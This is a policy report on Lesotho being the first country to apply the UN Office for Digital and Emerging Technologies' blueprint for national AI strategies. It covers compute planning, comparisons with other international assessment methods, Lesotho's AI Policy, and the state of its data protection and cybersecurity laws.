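# Lesotho's use of the United Nations blueprint for national AI strategies

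## What Lesotho announced in September 2026

In September 2026 Lesotho, a small kingdom in southern Africa, became the first country to apply a United Nations method for writing a national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Samuel Ntsokoane Matekane announced this during the week of the UN General Assembly's high-level meetings in New York. The method, called the UN Blueprint in this report, combines an interactive online platform with a series of steps meant to take a government from a mandate to an adopted and costed strategy. Lesotho also began Phase One of a national effort to secure compute, the processing power that AI systems run on. *Lesotho AI Blueprint* (Diarra, 2026), published in the Rio Times, reported that the plan had no budget at that point.

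Lesotho has about 2.3 million people. South Africa surrounds it completely, so every cable that connects it to the wider internet crosses another country's land. Average income is a little over a thousand US dollars a year. The UN counts Lesotho among the least developed countries, its category for states that combine low income with poor health and schooling and an economy that outside events can easily upset. Nthati Moorosi, the minister responsible for technology, named both handicaps, the poverty and the missing coast, at a UN science forum in New York in May 2026, according to TechAfrica News (2026). On the Human Development Index, which rates health, schooling and income together on a scale from 0 to 1, the country scored 0.550 for 2023, a figure from UNDP's *2025 Human Development Report (HDR) Press Release* (2025). (UNDP is the United Nations Development Programme.)

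Money was getting tighter as the AI plans took shape. When the African Development Bank (2025) approved a five-year, $209 million strategy for Lesotho, it cited a new 15 per cent US tariff on the country's clothing exports and a loss of development aid. The sums discussed for data centres are much larger than $209 million.

The UN Blueprint comes from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which the General Assembly established on 1 January 2025. The office is the UN system's focal point for digital technology and brings governments, companies and experts together. Its head is Amandeep Singh Gill, an under-secretary-general and the UN's special envoy on digital technology.

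### The launch in New York

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) scheduled the launch for Monday 21 September 2026, at an event in Manhattan. *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, ODET's programme for the event, lists a session from 9:45 to 11:00 on the launch of the UN Blueprint and "its first country application, in Lesotho". Matekane was to open the session. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, was to give the framing remarks, and Mehdi Snene of ODET was to demonstrate the platform. Gill was to give the closing remarks.

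The panel in between brought together representatives of governments and of possible funders and suppliers. Moorosi was on it, with ministers from Senegal and Guinea, a managing director of the German development agency GIZ and a marketing chief from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The moderator, Magali Koyo, works on data centres at Microsoft. Companies that sell computing therefore had places in the session where Lesotho was to present its plans, though this is not evidence of a deal.

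The programme shows what the organisers planned, and reports from the same week cover some of what happened. Matekane arrived in New York on 20 September with Moorosi in his delegation, according to a Government of Lesotho release, so both of the country's speakers were in the city on time. Namibian Sun's *Lesotho becomes first to implement UN AI Blueprint* (2026) reported Matekane's announcement that Lesotho was the first to implement the blueprint. The article is credited to APO, which distributes press releases for the Lesotho government and others, so it probably repeats the government's own account with little independent checking. Whitehead's *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint* (2026), published by the news site iAfrica, reported the same claim and the start of Phase One. The announcement is therefore well attested, but the programme is the only source for the rest of the speaker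 list.

### Phase One and the computing behind it

Understanding Phase One requires three terms. An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers. Computers repeatedly run through a large body of data, compare the model's output with what it should have been, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, such as a farmer's question about a sick crop. Training happens in large bursts, while inference continues for as long as people use the service, with a load that varies by time of day.

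Both kinds of work consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An accelerator is a chip that does many of these calculations at once, and the best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Data centres house these chips. CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning* defines a data centre as a facility for the computing equipment and other infrastructure that store, process and manage digital information. The other infrastructure includes the electricity supply and cooling, which account for much of the difficulty for a country like Lesotho.

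How much computing power a government needs depends largely on what it wants from AI. A ministry that wants a chatbot can use a model someone else has trained and pay only for inference, on machines that may be in another country. Adapting such a model to Sesotho, the national language, takes a modest amount of training. Training a large model from scratch requires many accelerators in one place for weeks or months.

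Phase One appears to begin with that question. In Whitehead's headline, Lesotho starts with what it needs before what it builds, which suggests that it will assess demand before deciding on any construction. ODET's programme fits this reading, listing Lesotho's "entry question" as access to compute and infrastructure "under real energy and water constraints". An entry question is presumably the problem a country starts from when it uses the method, and another government might start from skills or data.

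Whether to start with compute is debatable. A strategy that begins with infrastructure can lead to plans for a data centre because that is what the experts involved know how to plan, even when rented inference would be enough for the first few public services. But a data centre is also about the most expensive part of an AI strategy and the hardest to undo, so a government has good reason to work out the cost early. The order in Whitehead's headline partly addresses the first concern, provided that the needs assessment can lead to a recommendation that Lesotho build little or nothing.

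Lesotho also has a pressing reason to estimate the state's computing needs now. By early August 2026, a far bigger project had won approval. Telecompaper's *Convalt backs Lesotho's USD 6 bln Kobong Project* describes a hydropower and AI data centre development worth 100 billion maloti, or $6.2 billion, backed by the American firm Convalt. That is about thirty times the value of the African Development Bank's five-year strategy for the whole country. Thomas Hines, the US chargé d'affaires, called it trade over aid. An assessment that started in September came too late to inform that approval, but the government can still use it to work out how much computing the state itself could use, which a commercial developer has no particular reason to do.

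### What "first" means

The claim is true but fairly narrow. ODET put the launch of the UN Blueprint and its first application in the same 75-minute session, so no other government had had a chance to apply the public version before Lesotho did. Diarra's description of Lesotho as the UN's first country test of a new method is probably the most accurate short account, though the test could still go badly.

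ODET describes the end point of the method as an "adopted, costed and achievable" national AI strategy. In September, Lesotho had only begun that process, without a budget, and had not yet costed or adopted a strategy.

Another African country, Mauritius, had already launched an AI strategy with support from UNDP in April 2026. UNDP's own method is to assess a country's readiness for AI, hold workshops where officials, companies, academics and civil society write the strategy together, and turn the result into a roadmap. On paper, this is close to what ODET offers, so the two UN bodies have overlapping and perhaps rival products. Lesotho is the first country to use ODET's.

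### Three blueprints

The word "blueprint" causes confusion because Lesotho is involved with three of them. The UN Blueprint appears as "Blueprint for National AI Strategies" in ODET's programme, while Whitehead calls it "Blueprint for National AI and Data Strategies". The longer name is easier to mistake for Lesotho's separate plan on data.

The Data Centre Blueprint is Lesotho's own design study. In August, Moorosi described it as covering the technical, environmental, institutional and financial design of a national data centre, in a report that the government republished (Government of Lesotho, *DPM Commends Advancing Digital*). CADE adds that the work should produce a roadmap for the centre, with possible partners. The Ministry of Information, Communications, Science, Technology and Innovation (the ICT ministry from here on) leads both the study and the AI strategy. Phase One ought to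 inform the study, because the size of the centre depends on how many machines it must hold. But officials were already working on the design at a workshop in August, a month before the announcement of Phase One.

The Data Value Creation Blueprint covers information that public bodies hold and how the country might benefit from it. The ICT ministry is drafting it with GIZ and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments on digital policy. Lesotho was one of the first countries that the programme selected, along with Senegal and Kenya, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Among First Countries to Develop Data Value Creation Blueprint*. This is separate from the "first" that Matekane claimed in New York.

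| Name | What it is | Who leads it | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Blueprint | Method and online platform for writing a national AI strategy | ODET | New; Lesotho is the first country to apply it |
| Data Centre Blueprint | Design study for a national data centre | ICT ministry, with UN support | In preparation |
| Data Value Creation Blueprint | Plan for using public data | ICT ministry, with Smart Africa and GIZ | In draft |

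Lesotho has finished its Artificial Intelligence Policy and Implementation Plan (the AI Policy), which sets principles and broad aims. The UN Blueprint should help it produce a National AI Strategy. According to CADE, the strategy will turn the policy's aims into specific priorities and actions without adding new principles.

### Timeline, January 2025 to October 2026

The AI Policy appears under several dates because officials called it an achievement about a year before they published it. After September, the government turned to announcing other digital projects, and none of the October headlines below mentions the UN Blueprint or Phase One.

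- 1 January 2025: The General Assembly establishes ODET.
- August 2025: Taye Amssalu, UNDP's deputy representative in Lesotho, credits the country with having developed a national AI policy in 2024/25, one of few in Africa, in Public Eye's *Lesotho charts AI future* (2025). The OECD, the club of mostly rich economies that keeps a database of AI policies, gives 2025 as its start year.
- Early February 2026: Matekane presents Lesotho to investors at the World Governments Summit in Dubai as a base for data centres that run on renewable power, as reported by Mosima, in *Lesotho's Matekane courts carbon-market cash, partners for water and clean power*.
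- 22 April 2026: Lesotho's contact point adds the AI Policy to the database of the OECD (2026). The entry notes that the country has no law specific to AI.
- 6–7 July 2026: At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, the Government of Lesotho argues that the central question for small states is how to build capacity, data systems, institutions and infrastructure.
- 15 July 2026: The government reports the first workshop on the Data Value Creation Blueprint, a date that comes from the news list in Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Among First Countries to Develop Data Value Creation Blueprint* (2026).
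- By early August 2026: The Kobong hydropower and data centre project wins approval.
- By mid-August 2026: Lesotho signs up in Shanghai as one of 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body, according to Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Joins the Founding Members of WAICO*.
- 17 August 2026: Lesotho publishes the AI Policy, and a five-day workshop on the National AI Strategy and the Data Centre Blueprint opens in Maseru, the capital.
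- 16 September 2026: A Government of Lesotho release has the draft Data Value Creation Blueprint on the table.
- 21 September 2026: ODET's programme has the launch of the UN Blueprint in New York, with Lesotho as its first application.
- 24–25 September 2026: Press reports carry Matekane's announcement and the start of Phase One.
- 12 October 2026: The government announces that it has joined a continental alliance on AI, data and digital skills, a step towards a Smart Africa Digital Academy, in Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Joined a Continental Alliance to Advance AI, Data and Digital Skills*.
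- By 20 October 2026: The government presents AI chatbots for farmers as its own completed work in Government of Lesotho's *Through New Artificial intelligence (AI)-Powered Chatbots Developed by Lesotho Government*.
- 21 October 2026: The Government of Lesotho restates its commitment to secure data exchange between public institutions.
- 26 October 2026: The farm chatbot turns out to be unfinished. Whitehead (2026), in *Lesotho Developing AI Chatbot to Advise Farmers*, reports that the government is still developing it.

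## How the UN Blueprint turns a mandate into a costed strategy

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies describes the UN Blueprint in only a few sentences of its event programme. In that description, the process starts with a mandate (an instruction from the top to write a strategy) and ends with a strategy that is adopted, costed and achievable.

Most of the process for turning a mandate into a costed strategy is not public. The programme does not list the steps or specify what officials enter into the platform, whether software drafts any of the text, where the prices in the costing come from, or who judges whether a strategy is achievable. Apart from a concept note for the whole day, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) does not appear to have released a manual, an open version of the platform or a record of Mehdi Snene's demonstration. In early November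 2026, six weeks after the launch, the news items ODET displayed did not include the UN Blueprint either.

### From mandate to adoption

The process can be divided into five stages: mandate, diagnosis, priorities, costing and adoption. ODET names the mandate, costing and adoption. Diagnosis and priorities are inferred from what the other methods contain, and from a government's need to find out where it stands and choose what to do before it adopts a costed plan.

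*Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), is the fullest public guide to developing a national AI strategy. It draws on more than 30 national strategies and divides the process into seven modules across three phases (prepare, design and launch). Bjurman Bergman and Appaya found that governments usually need 8 to 10 months to complete all three. Lesotho is not obliged to follow the handbook, but it is a useful comparison for the UN Blueprint.

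Bjurman Bergman and Appaya recommend an explicit instruction from the head of state or government, and a task force whose written terms of reference give it authority over the whole process. In Lesotho the ICT ministry leads, and Prime Minister Matekane's announcement in New York shows that the head of government supports the work. Written terms of reference can also settle what happens when the finance or energy ministry disagrees with the ICT ministry, which a speech does not. They would also have to define how the drafting team relates to the bodies in the AI Policy, which the OECD lists as a policymaker, an independent regulator and an advisory Data and AI Committee. Readers can check the mandate by looking for a published government document that names the lead body, the members and a deadline.

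Diagnosis should produce a baseline, a dated description of what the country already has. In the World Bank's version, the task force surveys existing policies, lists the people and organisations with a stake, and reviews connectivity, computing, data and skills. Later it identifies which existing policies address each aim of the strategy and what is missing. Between 10 and 20 interviews often give a good picture, provided they include people who build AI systems or might use them. Because officials and their advisers make these judgements, outsiders can best check the baseline by looking for numbers with sources. For Lesotho, those numbers would include the computing the state can already use and the electricity and water it could spare for more. An entry question carries a risk at this stage because it can narrow what the team examines. A team that starts from computing, for example, could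 measure the electricity supply carefully but fail to find out whether clinics keep their records on paper.

Choosing priorities is a political decision that belongs to ministers. The result is a short list of sectors and uses, with trackable actions attached. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya offer "deploy AI systems in 10 government agencies by 2027" as a model action, and want every action to specify what, who, how much and by when. In their examples, "how much" means the size of the target, not the price. A strategy with twelve priority sectors and no rejected ones has not set priorities, so a reader can judge a list of priorities by what the government left out.

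ODET promises more on costing than the World Bank does. The implementation plan in the World Bank's handbook lists a responsible body, an output, an indicator and a timeline for each action, but no cost, although the handbook stresses elsewhere that a strategy needs enough money, people and technology. According to the Government of Lesotho, the deputy prime minister also raised costs at the August workshop, asking for decisions that take account of them along with evidence, risks, water, energy and skills.

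A useful costing separates set-up costs from running costs. For example, a hypothetical advice service for farmers might cost $200,000 to set up and $150,000 a year to run, or $950,000 over five years. If a donor offers to pay for the set-up and the first two years, a total of $500,000, the government must find the remaining $450,000 in years three to five. Because a single total would hide this, a good strategy has a line for each action showing the set-up cost, the yearly cost, who pays in each year and the amount that nobody has yet agreed to pay.

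The finance ministry should check those lines, since it will be asked to pay for them. Outsiders could usefully ask two questions from the worksheet for the OECD's policy toolkit (OECD, 2026). Does the strategy have a budget line covering several years? And does the government track the money that companies and development partners put into AI, and coordinate it with the strategy? A fully costed strategy can fail both tests, because a cost estimate doesn't commit anyone to provide the money.

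Adoption in a parliamentary system like Lesotho's normally means a cabinet decision, which readers can confirm from a dated announcement and a published text that includes the cost tables. Inclusion in the next national budget is a harder test, and the timing is awkward because Lesotho's financial year starts on 1 April. If the work takes the usual 8 to 10 months, counted from either the August workshop or the New York launch, the strategy will be ready between mid-April and late July 2027 and would just miss the 2027/28 budget. Unless the government sets money aside early, passes a supplementary budget or finds a donor, the first regular funding would come in April 2028.

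"Achievable" is the hardest of ODET's three adjectives to define, and ODET has not published a test for it. A sensible test would be to check, for each action, whether each responsible body has the capacity, resources and authority to do its part. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya tell governments to consider this before assigning responsibilities.

### What the other methods ask and produce

Several international bodies already help governments at one or more of these stages. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in December 2022, after member states asked for a way to measure their progress. The methodology grew out of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It breaks the Recommendation's themes into more concrete indicators and divides the work between UNESCO and the country, according to a summary of UNESCO's *Readiness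 assessment methodology*. The resulting diagnosis for Cambodia, for example, was that the country had worked on data protection and cybersecurity laws but still lacked a finalised national AI strategy, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).

UNDP's version is the AI Landscape Assessment. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (UNDP, 2026) draws on 26 of these, completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. It does not rank the countries or treat them as a representative sample. It argues that AI often reaches a government before any strategy does, through purchases, suppliers' platforms and projects in particular sectors. An assessment should therefore look at what is already in use and where the government has become dependent on others. This approach is useful for Lesotho because an inquiry that begins with the machines the country needs could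 easily overlook the AI tools its ministries already rent as part of ordinary office software.

The work that follows a UNDP assessment varies by country. In Malawi, according to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend*, the assessment linked possible uses of AI to the practical conditions they depend on, including data, skills, computing and safe testing. UNDP helped Zimbabwe, Ghana and Mauritius with their national strategies, and also provided training for officials in Zimbabwe and Ghana.

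The OECD's 2026 toolkit is much lighter, consisting of a six-part online questionnaire and a search tool for finding examples of what other governments have done. The OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* puts the time at 15 to 30 minutes per part, so a well-informed team could finish in one and a half to three hours. The questions adapt to the country. For example, the toolkit skips the question about rules for sharing high-performance computers if a government has no access to suitable GPUs. At the end, the government has a list of its existing policies, gaps, and priorities. The OECD states that the toolkit does not draft strategies or implementation plans.

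The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit has weaknesses that matter for a country like Lesotho. The OECD admits that its collection may have too few examples from lower-income countries, and *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* states that nobody at the organisation checks whether the policies in the examples worked. The toolkit had no formal end-to-end test with users before its first release. Its answer scale also puts "No" and "Don't know" in a single box, so the answer doesn't distinguish a ministry that has no computers from one that has no inventory of them.

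| Method | What it asks | What the government has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, for the World Bank | Where the country stands, where it wants to go, and who will do what by when | A strategy of its own writing, with an implementation plan and indicators |
| UNESCO | How ready the country is to apply UNESCO's ethical principles for AI | A report on readiness |
| UNDP | What conditions and dependencies shape AI adoption | An assessment, followed in some countries by help with a strategy |
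| OECD | Which policies exist in six areas | A list of gaps, with foreign examples |
| ODET | In Lesotho, how to get computing within energy and water limits | By ODET's description, an adopted and costed strategy |

On this comparison, the early stages of the UN Blueprint largely repeat existing work. Lesotho does not need a new platform to find out which laws it lacks, and every assessment takes up the time of the same few officials. Ghana, for example, launched the UNESCO assessment to inform its forthcoming AI strategy, as CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy* reports, while UNDP was also helping to shape the strategy. The two contributions may well have fitted together, but a government with a smaller staff would find it harder to handle both.

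The UN Blueprint has more to add on costing and on physical limits, the second of which the OECD's questionnaire largely omits. The OECD worksheet has ten questions in its part on energy, connectivity and compute. They cover matters such as access to GPUs, barriers to cloud services, regional sharing, and whether the government has assessed national demand for computing and linked the findings to investment decisions. None concerns the supply of electricity or water, so a country could answer yes to all of them and still plan a data centre that its grid cannot power. Lesotho's entry question raises those limits at the start, when they can still change the plan.

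ODET's method is narrower than the World Bank's in one respect, because the UN Blueprint is designed to produce a separate national AI strategy. The World Bank paper does not assume that every country needs one, and says a government may do better to include AI in a wider digital plan. This difference probably matters little for Lesotho, which had already chosen to write an AI strategy, but a later user with a good digital strategy might be better off adding a chapter on AI to it.

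### Whether governments carry their strategies out

Governments had published more than 75 national AI strategies by 2025, according to a figure Bjurman Bergman and Appaya cite from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The share of promised actions finished on time and within budget would be more informative, but most of the strategies have not run long enough for anyone to measure it well. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya therefore draw lessons about delivery from older programmes for broadband, online public services and digital identity. These programmes suggest that scattered projects, weak support among the people involved and a lack of advance planning could also cause trouble for AI strategies. The evidence is indirect, but the ministries that ran those programmes are often now in charge of AI.

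Rwanda has one of the clearer African AI plans. Its technology ministry led the drafting, and the government then divided the work among several bodies, with a new Responsible AI Office to monitor progress. The World Bank's handbook reproduces the summary for one priority area, skills. It lists six activities over the five financial years from 2023/24 to 2027/28, each with a lead institution, so citizens can see which office to ask about delays.

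The same page also shows weaknesses in such plans. The Responsible AI Office leads three of the six activities, so a slow start at this new office would delay half of the skills programme. The main indicator is the number of professionals trained in data and AI skills. Under the handbook's definitions, this is closer to an output (something the programme delivers) than an outcome (a change that follows from it), and Rwanda could reach its target even if no trainees used the training at work. The summary also has no budget column. The full plan may well have one, but a reader of the summary cannot tell whether a late activity was badly run or never funded.

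Nigeria focused on consultation. More than 120 researchers, companies, officials and civil society representatives produced a draft strategy at a four-day workshop, and the country published it in August 2024. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya call this approach uniquely inclusive. They also describe two promising Nigerian projects, software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays and a six-week trial of AI tutoring after school, but do not attribute either to the strategy. It is often hard to tell whether a strategy led to a project, because a hospital or university may start one for its own reasons and a government can later count it as a result of its plan. To credit the strategy, a reader needs some sign that it changed the project's funding, timing or size. The reader also needs to know that the project is finished, which was in doubt with Lesotho's farm chatbot.

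Observers disagree about what most often holds strategies back. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) emphasises institutions, and calls for governments to narrow the gap between ambition and delivery by writing AI strategies into law and building stronger public bodies. A law makes a plan harder to drop quietly after an election, but does not by itself fund it. UNDP puts more weight on people. It argues that a country can have both a strategy and good data infrastructure and still fail to act on them because the officials with the power to decide lack the knowledge to commission or govern AI systems. UNDP itself trains officials, so its diagnosis deserves some caution, but it is plausible for a small civil service, where one or two departures can leave a programme with nobody who understands it.

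A poor country's strategy is likely to depend on money from outside. A report by the UN Secretary-General, summarised by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, finds that finance for building AI capacity in developing countries is fragmented and leaves large geographical gaps. The Secretary-General recommends that the General Assembly move towards a global fund. Until such a fund exists, a government with a costed strategy must take it from donor to donor, and each donor will probably choose the parts it likes. It is easy to find donors for training courses and pilot projects, but hard to find one that will pay for electricity and salaries in year four.

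### The objection to templates

A government that uses an international template such as the UN Blueprint may end up with a strategy much like its neighbours' and no money to carry it out.

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya found that most national AI strategies converge on a few themes, such as economic growth, shared benefits and responsible use. They took their handbook's building blocks from the most common areas of focus in those strategies, and they advise countries to adapt them. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, similarly benchmarked leading and emerging AI countries to build a toolkit with 17 dimensions and 39 indicators, according to Cyprus Mail's *DCO unveils AI-REAL Toolkit at G20 to advance responsible AI adoption* (2025).

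The assessments also encourage governments to produce more documents. The first question on the OECD's worksheet is whether the country has a national AI strategy, and Cambodia's UNESCO report lists the lack of a finalised one among the shortcomings. An official can close that gap by publishing a strategy, whether or not it is carried out.

Strategies can be similar for good reasons. Many poor countries lack skilled staff, reliable data and a working data protection authority, so it makes sense that their strategies mention these gaps. Common headings also help a ministry find out how a neighbour handled the same problem. The OECD chose its six parts because they resemble the way governments already divide the work. Similarity is harmful when a government copies the choices along with the headings, or avoids choosing and promises a little of everything.

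Two features of ODET's method, the entry question and the costing, could guard against strategies that all look the same. The entry question is the stronger safeguard. Lesotho has scarce money, a small grid and competing claims on water, so it should make different choices from a coastal country with cheap gas. A team that starts from those constraints will find it hard to copy another country's infrastructure chapter. But if ODET offers every country a short menu of entry questions with a standard set of actions behind each, the strategies would still follow a template. Without a public manual, outsiders cannot rule that out.

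Once Lesotho publishes its strategy, readers can roughly test how specific it is by checking how many of its actions would make equal sense in Malawi. Some should, such as training civil servants. If nearly all do, including those on computing, power and water, the entry question did not lead to a strategy tailored to Lesotho.

Costing only partly answers the other half of the objection. It can expose a plan that the country cannot afford, and ministers have to compare a data centre with, say, ten years of rented computing and a training programme. But planners can produce a costing mechanically from other countries' standard prices, and the result may look precise but omit the cost of bringing equipment over a mountain road. Even an accurate costing does not provide any money. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya say that funding for implementation should be in place before a government spends time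 designing uses for AI, or the design work may be wasted. Lesotho began without a budget, so its costing has to serve as the argument for funding. That is a reasonable use, but the strategy then needs a version that the country can carry out if only a third of the money arrives.

The second country to use the UN Blueprint will provide better evidence than Lesotho of whether the method adapts to the country using it. Ministers from Senegal and Guinea, which unlike Lesotho have a coast, were on the panel at the launch. If either country started with a question about skills or data and ended with different priorities and costs from Lesotho's, that would be a fair sign that the method does adapt.

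## The policy, laws and skills Lesotho starts from

The National AI Strategy is meant to carry out Lesotho's AI Policy. The policy is ambitious for a country that has no data protection regulator yet and where about half the population does not use the internet regularly.

### What the AI Policy contains

The fullest public summary of the policy is its database entry, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Implementation Plan* (2026). It lists seven objectives:

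- establish leadership and governance for AI
- develop legislation and ensure compliance
- build AI capacity
- build and provide AI infrastructure
- use AI to raise productivity, diversify the economy and create high-value jobs
- make the use of AI inclusive and ethical
- promote international alignment and sustainability

The policy's priorities are healthcare, agriculture, education, public services and sustainability. "Public services" could cover almost anything a ministry does, so most of the specific choices still have to be made in the strategy.

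The policy takes a risk-based approach to regulation, with stricter rules where the possible harm is greater. For example, software that helps decide who receives a pension would need much more supervision than software that drafts a ministry's letters. The policy provides for safety and risk-management protocols for high-risk systems. It also includes ethics guidelines, programmes to reduce bias, audits and public participation. The strategy will have to define "high risk" clearly enough for an official to apply it to a purchase.

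The policy proposes that a policymaker, an independent regulator and a Data and AI Committee run this system. The committee would include people from outside government. Lesotho took a somewhat different position at the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Deputy Prime Minister Nthomeng Majara called for each sector to govern AI according to risk "through existing regulators", with human oversight and a means of redress wherever AI affects rights or public services (Government of Lesotho, *Country Statement of the Kingdom of Lesotho*, 2026).

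The two positions are compatible if the new AI regulator is a small office that coordinates existing regulators, with the central bank, for example, supervising AI in lending. But if the new regulator inspects AI systems itself, it will compete with the existing regulators for the same few specialists. The strategy needs to specify which arrangement the government intends.

Majara's other priorities in Geneva were skills and institutions, openness, and digital infrastructure such as electronic identity. She used "openness" to mean open-source software, open data, open standards and open AI models, which a country can adapt to local needs at lower cost and with less dependence on a supplier. She also proposed an international framework for making scattered public data usable by AI.

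The policy's implementation plan includes AI in schools, more computing resources, research centres, financial support and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. A monitoring framework sets indicators and targets for 2025 to 2030. The government published the policy after more than a quarter of that period had passed, so the early targets probably need new dates.

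### When the policy took effect

Officials and reporters have given different dates for the AI Policy because they were describing different steps. On 3 March 2025, ICT minister Nthati Moorosi told an African ministerial meeting that the policy was newly developed and validated, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho's AI Vision Takes Center Stage at Ministerial Round Table* (2025). "Validated" means that interested parties had reviewed and endorsed the text. Moorosi said in ITWeb Africa's *Lesotho accelerate AI roadmap* that more than 100 of them did so for the AI Policy and two related policies, on data management and on sharing broadband infrastructure.

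Later accounts differ on the status of the AI policy. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #54 Advancing Lesothos Digital Transformation Policies* (2025), a report on a session at a UN internet forum that June, describes the policy as still in development. The ICT ministry's principal secretary, Kanono Ramashamole, counted its adoption among the achievements of 2025, according to Independent News Eswatini. In February 2026 a Government of Lesotho download page still labelled the implementation plan a draft, version 0.1, although the page may have been out of date.

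Moorosi then signed all three policies at a public ceremony in Maseru, which Motsoeneng describes in *Lesotho takes major step in digital transformation*. The signing most likely took place in the first half of 2026, because the article was online by 12 June 2026 and Moorosi used the same ceremony to launch construction of a digital studio that Ramashamole had listed among the ministry's plans when he looked back on 2025. Publication followed on 17 August, according to CADE.

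In Geneva, Majara called the document "the AI Policy of 2025". That name is reasonable for the text, but the minister signed it in 2026. The signature makes it official policy, which ministries are expected to follow, but not law. Only Parliament can create offences or give a regulator the power to inspect and fine companies.

### The August workshop in Maseru

The ICT ministry and the United Nations in Lesotho held a workshop in Maseru from 17 to 21 August 2026 to advance the National AI Strategy and the Data Centre Blueprint. Experts came from as far away as Senegal, and diplomats from China and the United States attended. The discussions drew on the African Union's AI strategy and data policy framework and the European Union's AI Act and data protection regulation, according to Channel Africa's *Lesotho steps up AI focus with high-level workshop*. The European laws are useful models for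 sorting AI by risk, but they rely on well-staffed regulators in every member state.

Majara, who was acting prime minister that week, gave the keynote address. She asked participants to weigh the environment and technology transfer as well as cost, water, energy and skills. By technology transfer she meant whether Basotho (the people of Lesotho) would gain the know-how along with the machines. She wanted the data centre to be an investment for the country. ITWeb Africa also reported that she warned against investing blindly in AI without the necessary safeguards and capacity.

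Moorosi sounded more eager to proceed. The Government of Lesotho reported that she saw the week as a time to make decisions and commit to AI infrastructure, and that on the final day participants worked on a roadmap for implementing the data centre, along with priorities and partnerships. Such a roadmap tends to assume that the country will build something. The government does not appear to have published the roadmap or a list of the workshop's decisions, either of which would show how far Majara's cautions changed the plan.

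### Which digital laws are in force

Lesotho has a general data protection law in force. Its cybersecurity and electronic transactions laws are still bills.

| Area | Main instrument | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Data Protection Act, 2012 | In force since 22 February 2012; no regulator as of April 2026 |
| Cybercrime and cybersecurity | Two separate bills | Awaiting approval by the National Assembly in July 2026 |
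| Electronic transactions | A bill from 2013 | Not enacted as of mid-2025 |
| AI | None | The AI Policy proposes legislation |

On paper, Lesotho's *Data Protection Act, 2012* offers an AI programme many useful safeguards. Organisations may collect personal data only for a specified purpose, and they must keep it secure and report breaches. The Act also restricts decisions that have a legal or other significant effect on someone and are based solely on an automated profile of their personality or habits. This rule could cover a program that rejects loan applicants because of their spending habits, but probably not one that looks for tuberculosis in X-rays.

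The Act also applies to rented computing. A ministry that gives personal data to an outside company for processing needs a written contract that covers confidentiality and security. It may send the data to a third party abroad if, for example, a law or contract holds the recipient to similar protections, or the person concerned consents. The Act therefore allows ministries to use foreign data centres, but someone has to check that the contracts meet these requirements.

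That job would naturally fall to the Data Protection Commission, which did not exist 14 years after the Act came into force. In Lesotho News Agency's *Urgent Gaps in Cyber Security, Data Protection Outlined* (2026), 'Makamohelo Mofilikoane, the ICT ministry's chief legal officer, called its absence the biggest challenge. She said that many breaches go unreported and that citizens often never learn that someone has obtained their data.

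Organisations still have to obey the Act, and Mayet & Associates' *Data Protection Compliance in Lesotho* (2025) warns businesses against assuming otherwise. A citizen can sue for damages, and a court can impose a fine of up to 50,000 maloti (about $3,100), up to five years in prison, or both. If the offender is a company, its chief executive serves the sentence. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a regulator when the victim does not know about the breach. Without a Commission, nobody can approve codes of conduct or grant the special permission that the Act allows for using sensitive personal data in the public interest. The minister also needs the Commission's recommendation to make detailed regulations.

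Cybersecurity legislation has been slow for a different reason. The National Assembly passed a combined bill on computer crime and cybersecurity in May 2022 (Mpaki, 2022, *National Assembly approves cyber-crime bill*), but that parliament dissolved before the bill became law. Ntšonyane reported that Moorosi later tried to revive it but withdrew the attempt after civil society resisted. Journalists feared that police could use a vague offence of illegal access to information against them, with fines of up to 5 million maloti. Moorosi argued that technology companies were hesitant to invest without a law, according to Newsday. Both concerns are reasonable, and splitting the bill in two may help, because Parliament can debate the criminal offences separately from the protection of computer systems.

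On 29 July 2026, ahead of the vote on the Cybersecurity Bill, the government launched an interim incident response team, a group of specialists who contain cyberattacks and restore services. Lesotho News Agency's *MICSTI Launches Cybersecurity Incident Response Team* (2026) reports two incidents that Moorosi cited to explain why the country needs one. In June 2023, an incident forced the government to shut down its financial management system, which put civil servants' salaries at risk of delay. Six months later, an attack on the central bank halted transfers between banks. The bill would give a permanent team a legal basis. Until then, the interim team probably has to rely on private companies to share information voluntarily.

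The bill on electronic transactions is the oldest of the three. The Commonwealth's *Lesotho Electronic Transactions and Electronic Commerce Bill* dates it to 2013 and describes provisions on consumer protection, encryption providers and online government services. Moorosi was still waiting for legislation in this area in June 2025, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #54 Advancing Lesotho's Digital Transformation Policies* (2025). Banking and payment laws cover part of the gap. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Lesotho Country Commercial Guide* lists one of them, the Payment Systems Act of 2014, among the rules for electronic transactions. These laws help with mobile payments but are less likely to settle whether an online application to a ministry counts as signed.

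### Turning one policy aim into an action

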